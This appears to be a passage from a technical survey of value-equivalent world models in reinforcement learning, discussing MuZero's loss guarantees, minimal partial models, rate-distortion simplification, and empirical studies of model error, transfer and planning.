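The clock on the wall behind the machine is a feature of this kind. A model in which the clock has stopped at noon gives the right values for policies that ignore the clock, but value equivalence has to hold for every policy in the set. If the set includes a policy of repairing a working machine whenever the clock shows an even minute, the value of that policy depends on the clock, and the model gets it wrong. So a model can drop the clock only if the set leaves out policies that react to it. A planner loses nothing by comparing only policies that ignore the clock, since one of them is optimal.

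Whether the class collapses for the set of all policies therefore depends on the environment. For the machine without a clock, it does collapse. Let r be the model's reward for running a working machine, and p its probability that the machine keeps working. The policy that repairs a faulty machine has values 6 and 2, and the policy that always runs has values 5.33 and 0. Matching both sets of values requires

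r + 1 + 2p = 6 and r + 2.67p = 5.33

The only solution is r = 4 and p = 0.5, which are the true values. The other three state-action pairs work out the same way, so four deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, determine the whole machine. The operator can choose between actions in both states, and each change of choice produces a new value function for the model to match, which adds equations. The ring has no choice of action, so it provides no such equations.

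An experiment with a grid called Four Rooms shows a larger class of models in practice. The grid has 104 squares, and here too the agent has a choice in every square. Moves succeed 80% of the time, and one corner gives a reward. The researchers trained 120 models from random starting points for each of several orders. The final models were more spread out at higher orders and most spread out for PVE. One PVE model often moved diagonally, which the environment does not allow. But the training used a sample of 100,000 policies and a limited number of steps, so the models matched the values only approximately, and some of the spread may come from the small remaining errors.

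### Optimal plans from an inaccurate model

Any model that is PVE for all policies yields an optimal policy, even if it is wrong in other ways. Suppose the model's best policy were not optimal in the environment. Then some other policy would have a higher value there in at least one state. Because the model assigns both policies their true values, the other policy would also have a higher value in the model, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy is the best one in the model.

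This argument compares only the best policy in the model with the best policy in the environment. Each has a best policy that is deterministic, so the model needs to be PVE only for deterministic policies. That set is much smaller than the set of all policies, which also includes stochastic ones, so a larger class of models can meet the requirement.

The three-state example in *Proper Value Equivalence* shows the difference. The states are in a row, and the agent can choose left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for moving left from state 2 to state 1, and for choosing left again in state 1, which keeps it there. All other rewards are 0. Choosing right in state 2 always leads to state 3 in the environment, but in the model it does so only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in state 2.

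A deterministic policy that goes left in state 2 never encounters the difference between the model and the environment. One that goes right in state 2 can never get back to state 1, so states 2 and 3 are worth 0 in both. The model therefore gives the correct values for every deterministic policy. A policy that chooses left or right at random sometimes returns from state 3, so the length of the detour affects its value. With γ = 0.5 and even odds, state 2 is worth 0.80 in the environment and 0.89 in the model.

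The researchers argue that, without further information about the environment or the agent, the models that get the value of every deterministic policy right form the largest class that guarantees optimal plans. If we drop one deterministic policy from the set, that policy could be the only optimal one, and a model that gets its value wrong might lead the planner to choose another. In Four Rooms, when the researchers restricted how complex the model could be, models trained on deterministic policies led to better plans than models trained on randomised ones.

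### What MuZero's loss guarantees

*Proper Value Equivalence* connects this theory to MuZero by showing that a variant of MuZero's loss limits the PVE error. The variant adds up the squared errors in value and reward over the unrolled steps, from k = 0 to K, and leaves out the policy error. Let V be the true value function of the behaviour policy and v the value function that the network has learned. The result is

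(size of V − T̃ᴷV)² ≤ C × expected loss

where C is a constant and the averages run over the states that the behaviour policy visits. The left side is the PVE loss for that one policy.

The proof begins by finding a minimum for MuZero's loss. The average of a squared error is at least the square of the average error, so random variation in the returns can only add to the loss. What remains includes:

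- the consistency error, which measures how far v is from satisfying the environment's own n-step Bellman equation
- the K-step value error, which measures how far the model's average value after K steps is from the environment's
- the reward errors along the way.

Next, the proof bounds the PVE error. Replacing the true V with the learned v adds an error proportional to the distance between them. Applying the environment's n-step operator to both multiplies that distance by at most γⁿ, so the distance is at most the consistency error divided by (1 − γⁿ). The K-step value error and the reward errors bound the rest of the PVE error, which is the disagreement between the environment and the model when both start from v. So a small loss implies a small PVE error.

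This result applies to a simplified version of MuZero. The proof uses squared errors, whereas MuZero sorts values and rewards into bins and uses a cross-entropy loss. The proof also assumes that the value from the tree search equals the value that the network predicts. Finally, it assumes smoothness, meaning that the largest error v makes in any state is less than g times its typical error over the states the agent visits, for some fixed number g.

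The constant C can also be very large. It equals a × b, where a = γᴷ(g + γⁿ)/(1 − γⁿ) and b = a + K + 2. With the original Atari settings (n = 10, K = 5 and γ = 0.997) and the smallest possible g, which is 1, C is about 4,800. An expected loss of 0.01 would then guarantee only that the PVE error is below about 7. If v's errors were concentrated in a state that the agent visits once in a million steps, g would have to be at least 1,000 and C would be about a billion. Returns also vary from game to game, so the expected loss usually stays above zero even for a perfect model. The result shows that minimizing the MuZero loss pushes a model toward PVE, but we can't use it to confirm that a trained model has reached PVE.

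The bigger limitation is that the result covers only the behaviour policy, while the guarantee of optimal plans requires the model to be PVE for every deterministic policy. If the machine's operator always repairs, the policy never runs the machine, so a model could be PVE for that policy while predicting that running the machine yields no reward. A planner using this model would never repair a faulty machine.

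MuZero probably does somewhat better than this, since its behaviour policy explores and changes during training. Grimm and colleagues had also interpreted its loss more favourably in 2020. They treated the action sequences that MuZero's predictions follow as many different policies, and the bins of its value prediction and the components of its policy prediction as many different functions. They conjectured that this variety might be enough to cover what a planner needs, and that it might explain why MuZero outperformed earlier agents of the same type. The 2021 bound averages over the behaviour policy's actions, so it leaves out whatever the loss enforces about individual sequences.

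If the shortage of policies is a real weakness, training on more of them should help, so the 2021 group added the extra loss on the values of past policies. To compute it, they periodically saved the agent's policy and value function in a buffer of 128. The recorded rewards came from the current policy rather than the saved ones, so the group reweighted them with a correction called V-trace. The agents played 57 Atari games for 500 million frames each, a fortieth of the original MuZero's play, with three training runs per game.

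The average score rose in 32 games, fell in 21 and stayed the same in 4. Some changes were large. *Road Runner* rose from about 152,000 to 572,000 and *Seaquest* from about 28,000 to 142,000, while *Wizard of Wor* fell from about 79,000 to 54,000. The modest overall improvement is consistent with the theory, but predicting more values also gives the network more to learn from, which could raise scores for reasons unrelated to the theory.

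### Complete models always qualify

A value-equivalent model can leave information out, but it doesn't have to. The true model is in every class described here, including the PVE class for any set of policies, because a model that is right about everything is also right about values. For the policies that ignore the clock, a model that tracks the clock perfectly and one that stops it at noon both have a PVE loss of zero.

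Which model an agent learns therefore depends on factors outside the theory. A small network may lack the capacity to record the clock, and the penalty on large weights somewhat favors leaving it out. A large network may record the clock anyway, because its encoder passes on much of the screen by default. In Four Rooms, differences in random initialization were enough to lead training to different members of the class.

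The theory also takes the states as given, whereas MuZero has to learn its own encoding of them. Grimm and colleagues left open whether training for value equivalence also produces a suitable encoding. If the encoder gives two situations the same latent state, the network has to predict the same value for both, so merging situations with different values causes errors. Situations that have the same rewards, values and best moves, now and after every later move, can be merged or kept apart without causing errors. For example, MuZero's loss would be the same whether two Go positions that differ only in an irrelevant corner had the same latent state or different ones.

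## What can a partial model leave out, and what does the omission cost?

A model can leave out a feature that is irrelevant to the task, such as a clock on the wall, and still give a planner the best policy. The theory of value equivalence allows that omission, but it doesn't measure what the agent saves, and it assumes a fixed reward. In *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, Alver and Precup (2023) argued that an agent in a large and changing environment should model only the features that matter for its task. They calculated the savings and then tested whether such agents cope better when the environment changes.

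### Relevant features

Alver and Precup describe each state as a complete list of its features. A partial model covers only some of these features. It predicts how they change and what reward follows, and it treats states that differ only in the other features as the same.

A robot is in a room with 20 floor squares. It can move in four directions and gets a reward of 1 for leaving through the door. The door may be locked, and stepping on a button unlocks it. The room also has a lamp with a floor switch, and a fly that hovers over one of the 20 squares.

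| Features in the model | States | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| robot's position, door, lamp, fly | 1,600 | full |
| robot's position, door, lamp | 80 | value-equivalent partial |
| robot's position, door | 40 | minimal value-equivalent partial |
| lamp, fly | 40 | partial, but useless for leaving the room |

The relevant features are those necessary and sufficient for building a value-equivalent model, which here are the robot's position and the state of the door. A value-equivalent partial model keeps all the relevant features, leaves out at least one other, and leads to optimal plans. A minimal one keeps only the relevant features. The model must also predict these features well, so a 40-state model in which the button does nothing would not be value equivalent.

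Alver and Precup use a looser test than proper value equivalence. Every policy that is optimal in the model must be optimal in the environment, but the model's values can be wrong. A model that halved every reward would pass, since the same policies would remain optimal. Their first theorem, that planning with a value-equivalent partial model loses no value, therefore follows directly from the definition.

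### What a smaller model saves

The minimal model saves both computation and data. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly updates the value of every state by looking at every state that could follow. Each round takes time proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The full model of the room has 40 times as many states as the minimal one, so each round takes 1,600 times as long. The full model would also need 40 times as many sampled transitions under a bound that Alver and Precup adapt from earlier work, because that bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

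They also bound the planning loss, which is the value an agent gives up because it estimated the transitions from limited data. With n samples for each state and action, and with known rewards, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

planning loss ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² × √( log(2 · F · A · Π / δ) / 2n )

R is the largest reward, F is the number of states in the model, and A is the number of actions. Π is the number of policies that would be optimal under some transition rule. F has little direct effect because it is inside a logarithm, but Π can grow exponentially with F. If Π included every deterministic policy, the 95% confidence bound for the full model of the room would be about six times the bound for the minimal one. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that the smaller model always does better.

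Alver and Precup tested the savings from partial models in a small grid world. A squirrel has 100 steps to reach a nut at the far end of its row, while a hawk patrols another row at five times the squirrel's speed. Bushes offer shelter. The squirrel also receives information about a cloud, the wind and the weather, none of which affects the task. Alver and Precup built seven models by hand, all including the squirrel's position.

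| Model | Other features | Value equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cloud | no |
| 2 | cloud, wind | no |
| 3 | cloud, wind, hawk's position | no |
| 4 | hawk's position and direction | yes, minimal |
| 5 | hawk's position and direction, cloud | yes |
| 6 | hawk's position and direction, cloud, wind | yes |
| 7 | hawk's position and direction, cloud, wind, weather | yes, full |

Planning with models 1 to 3 led to serious losses, while planning with model 4 led to none. Model 3 includes the hawk's position but not its direction, so the squirrel can't account for whether the hawk is approaching when it plans.

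Alver and Precup then compared models 4 to 7 in a version of the game with random transitions, using 3, 5, 10 or 20 samples for each state and action. Over 50 runs, the minimal model had the lowest planning loss, and the other partial models had lower loss than the full model. Planning time followed the same pattern. In a separate test, the minimal model reached good performance after fewer episodes than the full model. They plot these results without listing the exact values.

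The experiment confirms that modeling irrelevant features takes a lot of resources. But the researchers knew which features were relevant and supplied them, whereas a neural network has to discover them during training.

### When irrelevant features change

Their other experiments used neural networks and a grid with two rooms. The agent starts in the upper room and must reach a goal in the same room. Coloured balls move around the lower room but never affect the task.

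Alver and Precup compared three agents:

- a regular agent, trained with blue balls, whose encoder learned from both the value estimates and the model's predictions
- a value-shaped agent, also trained with blue balls, whose encoder learned only from the value estimates
- a value-shaped agent trained with balls of four colours.

All three agents did well with blue balls. When the researchers removed the balls, the regular agent failed completely, the value-shaped agent did better, and the four-colour agent did better still. The results were similar with red or grey balls, with boxes in place of balls, and on larger grids. So the regular agent had come to depend on objects irrelevant to its task.

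The four-colour agent was also better at long searches. On a large grid with blue balls, Alver and Precup had the search unroll the model for 20, then 40, then 80 steps. The regular agent's performance dropped significantly, while the four-colour agent stayed close to optimal. Each feature in a model is another source of errors that can build up over a long search.

However, the four-colour agent differed from the regular agent in both its encoder and its training environments. No regular agent was trained on four colours, so some of the advantage may have come from varied training alone. The problem is larger in the tests on four video games, where the corresponding agent trained on 100,000 levels and the other two on 200 or 500. The comparison between the regular agent and the first value-shaped agent is fairer, and it suggests a smaller improvement.

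They also changed a relevant part of the task, so that the goal gave a reward only if the agent had picked up a key. The four-colour agent adapted fastest and the regular agent failed to adapt. The original rooms had no key, so none of the agents could have learned to ignore one. The test therefore shows how quickly an agent can add a new feature, but not how much it loses by having dropped a familiar one. Alver and Precup acknowledge that they didn't test sequences of tasks, where they expect an agent would have to build up a set of minimal models.

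### Choosing how much to model

Under these definitions, a feature is either relevant or irrelevant. But in a large environment, many features may matter slightly, and an agent with limited time or memory can't learn them all. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) treats the choice of model as a trade-off between how much information the agent must acquire and how much reward it gives up.

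One example is an agent that plays N games at once, with each action applying to all of them. Rewards are at most 1 in the first game, 1/2 in the second, and 1/n in the nth. Each later game adds little to the total, but posterior sampling, a standard algorithm, tries to learn all of them. It keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, samples one before each episode, plays the best policy for that sample, and updates the distribution based on what happened.

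Arumugam and Van Roy add a simplification step in which the agent compresses the environment, using rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. The error, or distortion, is the largest squared difference between the Bellman operators of the true and simplified environments, over a chosen set of policies and functions. R(D) is the least information about the true environment that a simplified one can contain while keeping the expected distortion at or below D. At D = 0, the simplified environment must be value equivalent to the true one, and as D grows, it can leave out more.

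Before each episode, their algorithm works out the best simplification given what the agent currently believes. It samples an environment, simplifies it, and plays the best policy for the simplified version. The total reward that the agent can expect to lose over K episodes of H steps each is at most

√(Γ · K · R(D)) + 2 · K · H · √D

The first term is the loss from learning the simplified environment, and the second is the loss from simplifying it. Γ is a limit on the squared loss in an episode divided by the information the agent gains from that episode.

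Suppose an episode has 10 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, and Γ is 100. An exactly value-equivalent model requires 400 units of information, while one with a distortion of 0.0001 requires only 25. The bound on the average loss per episode is then:

| Episodes | Exactly value equivalent | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 |

The simplified model has the better guarantee early on, but its 0.2 penalty never goes away, so the exact model's guarantee eventually becomes better. The same formula can also be used in reverse, to find the lowest distortion an agent can reach when it can hold only a fixed amount of information, and so the performance it can expect.

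Arumugam and Van Roy also show that how hard a model is to learn depends on what it has to get right. In an environment with S states, their bound for learning an exactly value-equivalent model grows in proportion to S. If the model has to match only the values of actions under the optimal policy, the bound grows with √S.

All of these bounds assume that a finite Γ exists for every episode, and the proof is left for future work. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a shorter paper, points out that a classic algorithm can compute the best simplification when the set of simplified environments is discrete. How to do it in high-dimensional environments remains open. The analysis also assumes that the reward function, though unknown at first, stays the same.

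### When the reward changes

Suppose the robot's task changes so that it gets a reward only if it turns off the lamp before leaving. The 40-state model was perfect for the old task but can't represent the lamp. Planning with it for longer won't help, so the robot has to gather new data or reuse old recordings that show the lamp. The 1,600-state model needs only a new reward function, since the lamp switch works as before.

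Kim restates the general result that if an agent's latent state gives the exact probability of each true state, and the rules of the environment are known, the agent can compute optimal values for any reward defined on those states. The extra states of a full model are wasteful for one task but let the model be reused for others.

Which details an agent can ignore may also depend on its current goal. *VPFlow* (2026) describes a planning method whose value function takes the goal as an input. The method treats two predicted states as equivalent if they have the same value for that goal. Suppose one square is next to the button and another is next to the lamp switch, and both are three moves from the open door. The squares are interchangeable if the robot's goal is to leave, but not if its goal is to reach the button. More differences matter as goals are added. *Inverting the Bellman Equation*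 proves that, under certain conditions, with enough goals only the true transition rule gives the right values for all of them.

MuZero's training depends on the reward in the same way, so we might expect it to do poorly when the reward changes. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested this, along with the easier case in which the layout changes but the goal stays much the same.

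### MuZero on new levels

To study changes of layout, Anand and colleagues used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They trained the data-efficient Reanalyze version of MuZero on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames and tested it on new levels. They also tried adding three self-supervised losses, which train the network on its own observations without using rewards. The reconstruction loss works like Dreamer's decoder, and the self-predictive loss resembles EfficientZero's consistency loss. The contrastive loss trains the network to distinguish the encoding of a real future frame from those of unrelated frames.

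| Agent | Average score on new levels (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, with no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, with a value-equivalent model but no planning | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction loss | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

Learning a value-equivalent model helped even when the agent didn't plan with it, and the self-supervised losses helped more. With the contrastive loss, MuZero needed a third as much data to match its original score. The losses barely helped when training covered only 10 levels, but they helped a lot with 100 or more. Agents trained with self-supervised losses also generalised better than agents trained without them that had scored just as well during training.

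If MuZero had kept every relevant feature and dropped only irrelevant ones, extra information should have made little difference to its final score. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex, varied games, reward may be too weak a signal for learning even the task's own dynamics, much as Ye and colleagues suggested for limited data. A minimal model may be enough for good play but hard to learn from rewards.

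This is hard to reconcile with Alver and Precup's results, where letting the model's predictions shape the encoder made transfer worse, including on Procgen games. That may partly be because their regular agent saw only blue balls in the two-room grid, so nothing discouraged it from relying on them. But that doesn't explain the Procgen results, and the agents and losses differ too much between the two studies to identify the cause.

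### MuZero on new tasks

Anand and colleagues changed the reward by using Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object. They trained agents from camera images on 10 or 45 tasks, then tested them on new tasks, both immediately and after further training on those tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction loss |
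|---|---|---|---|
| **10 training tasks** | 85.2 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| New tasks, no further training | 6.8 | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| New tasks, after further training | 80.1 | 94.1 | 97.5 |
| **45 training tasks** | 55.9 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| New tasks, no further training | 10.8 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| New tasks, after further training | 78.1 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded 97.6% of the time on those tasks but only 26.5% of the time on new ones. Further training brought the success rate back up, and agents that had trained on other tasks learned faster than agents starting from scratch. The reconstruction loss made almost no difference before this further training. Final success rates were slightly higher with it, but it didn't reduce the total number of failures during that training.

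Anand and colleagues suggest four possible causes for the drop, only one of which is that MuZero left out features. Training on particular tasks may lead the model to over-represent the features that matter for them, so value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks. The other possible causes are that the training data came mostly from behaviour suited to the old tasks, that the agent had to discover what the new task rewarded, and that it could look back over only 15 frames.

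The reconstruction results count somewhat against omission as the main cause. Training the network to reconstruct the camera image should push it to record objects that didn't affect the old rewards, but this didn't help with new tasks at first. However, even an agent that records more of the scene still has to learn which outcome the new task rewards. A clearer test would give the agent the new reward function and check whether its existing model was good enough to plan with.

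### Keeping features for later tasks

In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) designed an agent that can take a new reward function directly. They point out that in both MuZero and Dreamer the reward predictor is a network trained on the old task, so a new task usually requires retraining it on new or relabelled data.

Tamassia and colleagues extend DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, by predicting a few named properties from the latent state, such as the agent's row and column on a grid. The reward depends only on these properties. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent is in the goal's column and 0.8 that it is in the goal's row, the predicted reward is their product, 0.72. If the goal moves, the designers change the row and column in the formula, and the agent can plan for the new goal without further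 experience. They report that this approach transfers better than purely neural models.

A partial model can be reused for a new reward only if that reward depends on properties the designers chose to include, so someone still has to anticipate which features later tasks will need. The rules of the environment also have to stay the same. Even then, reuse isn't guaranteed. *Before We Adapt* (2026), a study of world models that keep learning over time, found that reusing a model without further training can be difficult if its representation is sensitive to changes in the physical context.

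The named properties also have to represent what the designers intend. If the network learns them only from rewards, it can confuse two squares that have never held the goal and still predict every training reward correctly. The mistake would matter only once the goal moved to one of those squares. Tamassia and colleagues therefore also train the network on the correct property values, at least for some states.

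## Does MuZero's training produce a value-equivalent model?

MuZero's loss pushes its model towards proper value equivalence, but the bound that proves this is far too loose to confirm that a trained model has reached it. He and colleagues measured trained models directly. They trained 30 MuZero agents, each from a different random start, on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), another 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Training ran for 100,000 steps in Cart Pole, 1 million in Lunar Lander and 500,000 in Breakout. They saved each agent's network weights at several points to compare its early models with its late ones.

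In these three games, the agent can observe everything that matters, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. MuZero's deterministic dynamics function could therefore, in principle, be exactly right.

### Measuring a model's error

The test takes a real state and a sequence of n actions, and compares two discounted totals. One is the reward that the environment really pays for the sequence. The other is the reward that the model predicts when it encodes the state and unrolls the same actions. The value prediction error is the difference between them:

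error = | (uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ) − (r¹ + γr² + … + γⁿ⁻¹rⁿ) |

Here u is a real reward and r is a predicted one. Suppose the real rewards over three steps are 0, 0 and 1, the predictions are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The discounted totals are then 0.81 and 0.855, so the error is only 0.045, although two of the three predictions are off by 0.5.

To test a whole policy, He and colleagues average the gap over the action sequences the policy would produce in the real game, then take the absolute value of the average. An overestimate for one sequence can therefore cancel an underestimate for another, as value equivalence allows. The measure depends only on MuZero's encoder, dynamics function and predicted rewards, not on its value network.

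The measure is stricter than proper value equivalence (PVE) in one respect. The motionless model of the two-state ring is PVE, but it predicts a reward of 2 for the first step from state A, where the environment gives 3. Its error is 1 after one step and 0 after two. So a model can be PVE and still have an error at a particular horizon. However, MuZero's loss trains every predicted reward, and in a deterministic game a model that fully minimised it would have no such errors.

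### Errors on the agent's own policy

The behaviour policy should be the easiest for the model to evaluate, because it collects the training data. He and colleagues sampled states that each agent visited and estimated its model's error on the agent's own policy, over horizons no longer than the number of steps unrolled in training. Training unrolled 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, so no model had to extrapolate beyond its training range.

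Errors were close to zero over short horizons, but in every game they grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. He et al. conclude that the models cannot be fully value equivalent, since they are not accurate enough even for the policy that produced their data. A PVE model could have errors at some horizons, but they would eventually have to shrink toward zero, because both totals approach the true value of the policy. Ten steps may be too few to show this shrinking, so the result is stronger evidence that MuZero doesn't fully minimise its own loss than that it fails to learn a PVE model.

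The errors fell towards the end of training, which may mean the policy had settled down. He et al. warn against comparing errors from different stages of training, because an agent visits different states as it improves.

### Errors on other policies

Planning requires a model that can evaluate actions the agent wouldn't already take. To test this, He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 sequences, since the agent can only push the cart left or right) and of four actions in the other games. For each state, they ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them, and averaged the errors at each rank.

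The model's error was larger on less likely sequences. This pattern appeared in all three games and at every stage of training, and it became clearer over time. He and colleagues suggest that the behaviour policy becomes more deterministic with training, so the agent has less recent experience of the alternatives, with the machine operator who always repairs as the extreme case.

No sensible agent would try many of the unlikely sequences, so errors on them might not matter. He and colleagues therefore also tested each model on the same agent's policies from other points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps.

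Planning is limited when the model misjudges later policies. If the model wrongly predicts that a good policy earns little, searching more deeply won't reveal the policy, because it does earn little within the model. The agent can discover the policy's value only by trying it in the game or by reaching it through a series of smaller improvements.

### Planning without the value network

He and colleagues also measured how well the models support planning. In ordinary play, MuZero's search beat the policy prior by a wide margin throughout training, but the value network could account for some of that advantage. So they removed the value network from the search and instead estimated each new node's value by playing random actions inside the model, for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

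They ran this search with the learned model and with the true rules of the game. They also ran it with the policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability and so doesn't steer the search.

| Game | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some degree, far below the true model | beats the policy prior alone, by much less than the true model does |
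| Lunar Lander | fails completely | beats the policy prior alone, by much less than the true model does |
| Breakout | fails completely | improves with more simulations but never beats the policy prior alone |

The model clearly can't support planning from scratch, but the test is harsh. Training unrolled these models for 5 or 10 steps along actions the agent took, while the test unrolls them for up to 128 steps along random ones. MuZero's real search avoids most of this mismatch because it uses the value network at each new node. The comparison with the true rules is still fair, because the search with those rules also used random actions.

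The uniform prior did worse than the policy prior with either model, but in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the gap was larger with the learned model and didn't close quickly as the number of simulations grew. If the policy prior only saved time, search with the uniform prior should catch up given enough simulations. He and colleagues propose that the policy prior also keeps the search away from the model's mistakes. Training makes this prior imitate the behaviour policy, and the model is most accurate on the actions that policy favours.

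They checked this explanation in Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. With the policy prior, the search stayed closer to the actions the prior favoured, and the value errors along its simulated paths were smaller than with the uniform prior. The same mechanism keeps illegal moves out of MuZero's search in board games.

If the model contributes so little to improving a policy, it may help MuZero in some other way. He and colleagues speculate, without testing the idea, that it lets the agent represent values and policies more powerfully than a network that looks only one step ahead could. On this view, unrolling the dynamics function is mainly a useful way to structure the network's computation. Researchers had already found that networks whose structure resembles planning can do well even with model-free training. Anand and colleagues' Procgen result fits this view, since learning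 a value-equivalent model helped a Q-learning agent that never planned with it, but the extra training targets might also have helped by improving the encoder.

### When search helps

Even with an imperfect model, search may be valuable at some stages and not at others. MuZero's search chooses moves during training, supplies the training targets, and chooses moves after training ends. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) compared versions of MuZero that used search for only some of these purposes. The eight test tasks included two Atari games, 9 × 9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three simulated control problems.

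| What the agent uses tree search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| nothing (a one-step lookahead supplies the training targets) | 46.7% |
| choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| training targets | 68.5% |
| both | 90.3% |
| both, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

On this scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%. Most of the benefit comes from searching during training. In a related comparison, agents that searched after training scored only 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that followed the policy prior. In most tasks, as with the original Atari agents, the trained prior had apparently already learned what search could add. But search after training helped a lot in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

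The search also didn't need to be deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the agents still learned reasonable policies, even in Go and Sokoban. Deeper trees helped in those two tasks and in Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, but they hurt in Minipacman, a small maze game. A later variant, cited by He and colleagues, learned to play Go well with only two or four simulations per move. A two-step search uses only the model's first few predictions, which are the ones He and colleagues found to be accurate.

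The learned model was also not the main limit on search after training, since replacing it with the true simulator raised the median score by only about 2 percentage points. The exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where the score more than doubled with 625 simulations per move. But the simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the screen doesn't show, so no learned model could match it.

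He et al. found that the true rules helped much more, probably mainly because they had removed the value network, which Hamrick et al. kept. With a good value network and a good prior, the search depends little on the model.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at each level of the tree and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations were enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest estimated value. The resulting agent played much worse than the policy prior alone. Since the simulator was perfect, the errors must have come from the value network, which is unreliable for positions the agent rarely reaches. The prior therefore protects the search from errors in both the model and the value network.

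Longer searches can leave this protected region. At 625 simulations per move, agents using the learned model scored a median of 4.7 points below their normal level. Hamrick and colleagues also trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations and then made play much worse. Searching with the simulator worked somewhat better, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes.

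### When transitions are random

He and colleagues tested only deterministic games. When an action can have several outcomes, the wrong model can have the lowest loss, even with unlimited data. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) call a loss uncalibrated if its minimum can be a model or value function that is wrong by the standard we care about.

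Suppose a move leads to a won position, worth 1, with probability 0.6, and otherwise to a lost position, worth 0. A stochastic model predicts by drawing an outcome at random, and the loss is the squared difference between the value of that outcome and the value of the outcome that really followed. The two draws are independent, so even a model with exactly the right probabilities predicts the wrong outcome in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases, for an average loss of 0.48. A model that always predicts a win is wrong only when the position is lost, for an average loss of 0.40. Minimizing this loss would therefore favor the model that always predicts a win.

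Voelcker and colleagues prove that the loss contains an unwanted term:

average loss = (model's average value − true average value)² + variance of the model's predicted values + variance of the real values

Training can't change the last term, but it can reduce the middle one by making the model less random than the environment. They propose subtracting the model's variance from the loss. The agent can estimate this variance by sampling two or more outcomes from its own model, without further experience of the environment.

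| Model | Average loss | Variance of its predictions | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| always predicts a win | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| predicts a win with probability 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| predicts one merged latent state worth 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

After the correction, the true probabilities beat the certain win. The merged state in the last row does well under either loss because it gets the average value right and involves no random draw. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it can make this kind of prediction. Voelcker and colleagues list deterministic models as calibrated even in random environments.

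That narrows the earlier claim in *λ-models*, which proved that MuZero's way of learning values is biased when transitions are random and presented this as a limitation of MuZero in such environments. The proof assumes that the model samples random outcomes, which the original MuZero does not do.

In models that do draw random outcomes, the problem also affects the value function. Suppose the model already has the right probabilities and the network is learning what the two positions are worth. Whichever outcome the model draws, the real game was won 60% of the time, so the average target for each position is 0.6. Training on these targets alone would teach the network that winning and losing are worth the same.

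MuZero's loss also includes a term for the real position before any unrolling, which gives the correct targets of 1 and 0. If the two terms had equal weight, the network would converge to 0.8 for the win and 0.3 for the loss. Subtracting the variance doesn't fix this, because it corrects only the average value, not the value of each position. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and a standard model-free or model-based method for the values.

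The bias is large in small experiments. *λ-models* compared three ways of training a model that gives probabilities for the next state, using 16 random environments with 50 states each. The first was maximum likelihood. The second was IterVAML, a loss that matches the model's average predicted value to the real one and learns the value function separately. The third was a MuZero-style loss that trains the model and the values together. When each state had a 75% chance of leading to its main successor and nine others shared the rest, the error in the learned values was about 0.003 for maximum likelihood and IterVAML, and 2.5 for the MuZero-style loss. When the transitions were deterministic, all three errors were at or below 0.005. These figures come from models with enough capacity to represent the environment. Changing only how the MuZero-style agent learned its values made its errors almost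 identical to IterVAML's.

They also tested neural networks on a simulated humanoid learning to run, with random noise added to its actions. With a lot of noise, the MuZero-style agent lost more performance than the IterVAML agent and did no better than a baseline trained without either loss. But these networks used deterministic dynamics, so the argument about random draws can't explain the gap by itself.

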